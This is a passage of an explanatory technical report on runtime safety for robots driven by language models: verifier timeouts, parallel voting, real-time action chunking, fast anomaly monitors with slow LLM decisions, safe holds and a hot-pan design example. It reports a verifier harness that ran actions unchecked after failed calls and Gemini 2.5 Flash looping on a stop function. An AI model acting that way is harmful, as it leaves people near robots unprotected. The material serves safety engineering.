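*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a related problem with failed calls. In its general model of such systems, the controller keeps using the last value it received from the language model. That is reasonable for a speed limit, but if the last value was permission to move, a failed call would leave the old permission in force. Permission should apply to one action and lapse if nobody renews it.

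A check that fails to complete can also let an action through. In Hsieh and colleagues' simulated tests of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as verifiers, the software retried a failed request twice and, if both retries failed, executed the first candidate movement unchecked. This kept the experiment running and did no harm in a simulator. On a real robot that relies on the verifier for safety, running out of time should count as a rejection.

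### Waiting for the slowest model

Running several models in parallel is faster than running them one after another, but the system still has to wait for the slowest answer it needs. If it makes six independent calls and each is late 5% of the time, at least one will be late about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). At the same rate, with the 96 calls that VeGAS makes per step, at least one would be late more than 99% of the time. For all six calls to arrive on time in 95% of cases, each could be late at most about 0.85% of the time.

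Calls to the same server are not independent, because an overloaded server may delay all six. Delays are therefore less frequent than the calculation suggests, but when one occurs the robot may get no answer at all. Parallel calls also compete for the same hardware, which is probably why the battery system's planning time rose from 5.57 to 32.74 seconds with six samples and both checks.

The system can save time by stopping once the remaining answers can no longer change the result. With six voters, four matching votes are a majority. If all six would give the same answer, the system needs only the fastest four, and at least four answer on time in 99.8% of cases. It waits longer only when the early answers differ.

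This saves less time if every model must accept the action, because the robot can stop waiting early only if a model rejects it. In a system that works well, most proposals are good, so the robot would usually have to wait for the slowest of the six models.

Stopping as soon as a few answers agree is riskier. A five-model system that stops when two models agree is in effect taking a majority vote among three. In the earlier example with independent errors, that would raise the share of bad plans accepted from 0.9% to 2.8%. Designers should set the number of matching votes required based on the error rate they can tolerate, and the system should wait for that number.

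Sharing computation saves time without removing any votes. Black and colleagues timed a method that draws 16 candidate chunks from each of two versions of a policy and compares them. It took 223 milliseconds when each version processed the images separately and 169 milliseconds when they shared most of that work. The unmodified policy took 76 milliseconds. Hsieh and colleagues' software can also encode the images once per decision and reuse the result for both candidates.

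A faster policy also leaves more time for checking. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) describes a system that runs a VLA of about π0's size 30 times per second on one consumer graphics card.

### Checking the next chunk while the robot moves

A robot pauses between chunks of actions if it finishes each one before computing the next. It can avoid these pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. But the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching halfway makes the arm jerk violently.

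Black and colleagues solve this with real-time chunking. In their real-robot tests, a chunk has 50 commands of 20 milliseconds each, so it covers one second. The method works as follows:

1. After at least 25 commands, the robot starts computing a new chunk from the latest camera images.
2. The software estimates how long this will take, using the longest of the last ten delays. It freezes the commands that the robot will carry out in that time.
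3. The policy generates the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the frozen commands. It also takes the old chunk's later commands into account, but gives them less and less weight.
4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The researchers tested this on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They compared four methods in 480 trials and added artificial delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. With real-time chunking, the added delays did not slow the robot. A robot that paused between chunks got slower as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the robot shake so much that its protective stop activated.

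A 200-millisecond check would hold up each new chunk for as long as the artificial delay did, so these results suggest there is time for a fast verifier. They don't show what happens when a verifier rejects a chunk. In the example above, the robot starts computing with 25 commands left, which last 500 milliseconds. If the policy takes 140 milliseconds and the check takes 100, two attempts take 480 milliseconds, so the robot has to start a safe hold after a second rejection. The check on the current chunk must also have covered all 50 commands, since the robot may need the later ones while it tries again.

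Hsieh and colleagues' real robot leaves much less time for a check. It requests its next chunk when two commands remain, and those two cover only about 133 milliseconds of delay.

Several later methods are designed to tolerate longer delays. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the policy with simulated delays so that it learns to continue from frozen commands. This removes the extra computation while the robot runs, but the designers must choose the range of delays in advance, and an unusually slow check could fall outside it.

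The newer methods also try to correct for the time that passes during the computation. *VLASH* (2025) uses the commands still to be carried out to predict the robot's position when the new chunk starts. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the cameras will show at that moment. The paper compares the methods on simulated household tasks, using π0.5 and delays of 5 to 20 commands. The table below includes REMAC, from *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, which trains the policy to continue from incomplete or slightly wrong action sequences.

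| Tasks completed | 5 commands late | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching without adjustment | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Real-time chunking, trained version | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| REMAC | 90.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 73.9% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

Real-time chunking lost 16 percentage points here, although Black and colleagues had found no slowdown with delays of about 16 commands. Their experiment used a different main measure, progress over time, and most of its tasks let the robot keep trying until time ran out. Each team also tested its own method against rival methods. FutureRTC again had the highest success rates on a real two-armed robot, at delays of about 170 and 320 milliseconds, with 20 trials for each of three tasks.

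The policy can use predicted images to plan ahead, but the checks should use real ones. FutureRTC predicts how the image will change mainly from the robot's own planned movements, which contain no information about a person who is about to reach across the table. The predicted view may therefore show a clear table when a hand is already there, and a verifier that uses the same prediction would miss the hand too.

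Smooth motion can also hide a slow reaction. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as always having a next command ready, and notes that this does not guarantee success. *FASTER* (2026) treats reaction speed as a separate requirement that work on smooth motion often overlooks. If a hand suddenly appeared in front of a robot moving at half a metre per second, 300 milliseconds of frozen commands would carry the robot 15 centimetres towards it before the new chunk took effect. A separate monitor must therefore be able to interrupt frozen commands.

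Continuing from old commands may also make the robot less likely to change its plan. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) reports that real-time chunking can produce a narrower range of movements than the original policy when the demonstrators' actions depended on what they had done before. This could weaken best-of-N selection, because the verifier would have fewer distinct movements to choose from.

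### A fast monitor and a slow decision

Some decisions need more time than any chunk provides. If a delivery drone finds an unfamiliar object on its landing pad, a language model may need several seconds to judge whether landing is still safe. The drone cannot ignore the object while it waits, and it may not be able to stop immediately.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a fast monitor looks for anything unusual. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot moves in a way that keeps several safe options open while a slower model chooses among them. An earlier planner from the same group also kept fallback options open but did not account for the time needed to choose one.

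The fast monitor checks whether a scene is unusual, not whether an object in it is dangerous. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar descriptions have similar embeddings, so the software compares the new embedding with those from earlier normal flights. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold that 95% of the normal scenes stay below. The detector and the small model together took about 53 milliseconds on the drone's computer.

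The planner works out a normal route and a route to each safe option, such as a car park or an open field. It makes the routes to the safe options identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared section, usually slowing down, so every option given to the model is still within reach when the answer arrives. If the model classifies the object as harmless, the drone carries on.

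In simulation, Sinha and colleagues set K to 1.5 seconds and tested 500 scenarios. The drone reached the landing place the model chose in all of them. It succeeded in 23% with the earlier planner, which did not account for the model's delay, and in 15% with a planner that started searching for a safe route only after it detected the danger. The routes must therefore allow for the time the decision takes.

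The 100% figure shows that the drone could reach the chosen place, not that the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases; in the other 11%, the aircraft would have carried on. It also called for a fallback in 10% of harmless cases.

The monitor can also miss a danger, in which case the slow model never checks it. In simulated driving scenes, the small model used on the drone detected 69% of the anomalies. A larger one detected 95% at the same false-alarm rate, but took 0.32 seconds instead of 0.03. A false alarm does little harm here, because the drone only has to slow down until the slow model finishes its check.

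The guarantee also fails if the answer takes longer than the limit K. On the real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average, twice the limit in the simulation, and GPT-4 took 19 seconds. Designers therefore have to set K from measured delays, including the long ones. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time. A sensible default would be the option that is safest without further information, and the designers should choose it before the robot sets off.

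A person could make the slow decision instead, but then K might have to be 30 seconds or more. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would cover 75 metres in 30 seconds. It would need somewhere to hover, and the real drone in the experiment had such a holding zone for when both landing places were occupied.

In their survey, Du and Chan recommend the same division of labour for networked machines in general. The language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller keeps the machine stable. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs for such combinations as the main open problem. Without such proofs, a designer can test whether the robot stays stable after a late or wrong answer, but can't be sure that it always will.

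### When stopping is dangerous

Unlike an arm over a bench, some robots have to keep acting to stay safe. Several of the simulated tasks used by Black and colleagues are simple examples, including throwing, catching and balancing. In these tasks the policy controls forces rather than positions, so the robot has no command for holding its position while it waits.

| Robot | Danger of stopping abruptly | A safer hold | What limits the wait |
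|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls if the motors stop | Hover, then land at a place chosen in advance | Battery and wind |
| Humanoid in mid-step | It may fall on someone | Finish the step, stand or sit | Battery and stable ground |
| Car in traffic | Another car may hit it, or it may block the road | Slow down and pull over | Space at the roadside |
| Arm holding a hot or heavy object | The object may spill, slip or burn someone | Put it down at a place checked in advance | Heat and grip |

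The best way for a robot to stop can also depend on why it has to. In the humanoid test by Bajrami and colleagues, the robot had to stop if a person came within half a metre, but sit down if its battery fell below 15%. If it stayed standing, it might collapse when the power ran out.

A robotaxi that waits in a junction for an answer may avoid one risk but create another, as happened when the Waymo car kept a fire engine from reaching a fire. Before it asks, the car needs a place to go, or at least enough information to move out of the way without an answer.

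The stop command can cause problems if a language model controls it. In one session, Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted to a disconnected camera and a nearby person by calling the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its answer, so the robot could no longer respond to anything else. The researchers then limited the model to 20 calls per command, and it still reached the limit 21 times. They recommend a watchdog, a small independent program that steps in when the model takes too long. For a drone or a humanoid, the watchdog would have to start a suitable hold rather than cut the power.

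Bajrami and colleagues have tested the camera rule once on a real humanoid, with a local model. When they disconnected the camera, the robot did not move. The test shows that the parts work together, but a single trial isn't enough to estimate how often they would fail.

### A design for a mobile arm with a hot pan

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to carry a pan of hot soup from a cooker to a trivet on a table four metres away. It moves at half a metre per second, so the trip takes about eight seconds. Lowering the pan is the hardest step to undo, because the pan could burn the table or a person's hand.

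The robot should ask for approval before it picks up the pan, because waiting is easy while the soup is still on the cooker. It can then check at the table that the approved conditions still hold. The time limits below are examples and would need testing on the actual robot.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit | If the check fails or runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, before pick-up | Code confirms that the pan and trivet are in the latest image, the trivet is within reach and the cooker is off | 50 ms | Leave the pan where it is |
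| Human approval, before pick-up | A person looks at a live picture and approves lowering the pan at the marked spot | 60 s | Leave the pan where it is |
| Fast verifier, while moving | A small model checks each chunk while the robot carries out the previous one | 100 ms per chunk | Try once more, then stop gently with the pan level |
| Distance monitor, always on | Code looks for people and obstacles in the robot's path | 20 ms | Slow down or stop gently |
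| Final check, before lowering | Code compares the trivet's position and height with the approved values and looks for hands nearby | 50 ms | Cancel the approval and keep the pan raised |
| New request, at the table | The person looks at a new picture and decides again | 15 s | Take the pan back to the cooker |

A watchdog enforces each limit, so a model that never answers has the same effect as one that rejects the action. The distance monitor has to allow for gentle braking, because a sudden stop would spill the soup. Braking at half a metre per second squared, the robot needs one second and 25 centimetres to stop.

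Suppose the person approves the real trivet, but someone takes it away while the robot is crossing the room. When the robot reaches the table, its object detector mislabels a round paper mat as the trivet. The planner updates the destination and proposes lowering the pan onto the mat. This action is hallucinated because it refers to a trivet that is no longer there.

The updated destination passes the fixed rules again, because the detector's list contains a trivet within reach. The fast verifier also accepts the movement, because it looks much like the successful runs in its training data, in which the arm lowered a pan onto a flat, round object. The distance monitor detects nobody in the way.

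The final check catches the mistake. The mat is 30 centimetres from the approved position, and a depth camera measures almost no height where the trivet should stand 15 millimetres above the table. The software cancels the approval, and the arm keeps the pan raised and level. The robot sends a new picture and asks what is at the marked spot, with the choices "a trivet", "something else", "nothing" and "cannot tell".

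If the person answers "something else", the robot does not lower the pan. In this case, though, the person has left the room, so the request expires after 15 seconds. The robot then takes the pan back to the cooker, checking its movements as before.

The robot may also be unable to return the pan to the cooker, because someone has put another pot there or a child is standing in its path. It should keep checking its safe options while it carries the pan, as Sinha and colleagues' drone does during flight, and have a second place ready, such as a clear stone worktop. If the cooker becomes unavailable while the robot is still near the worktop, it can put the pan down there before it reaches the table.
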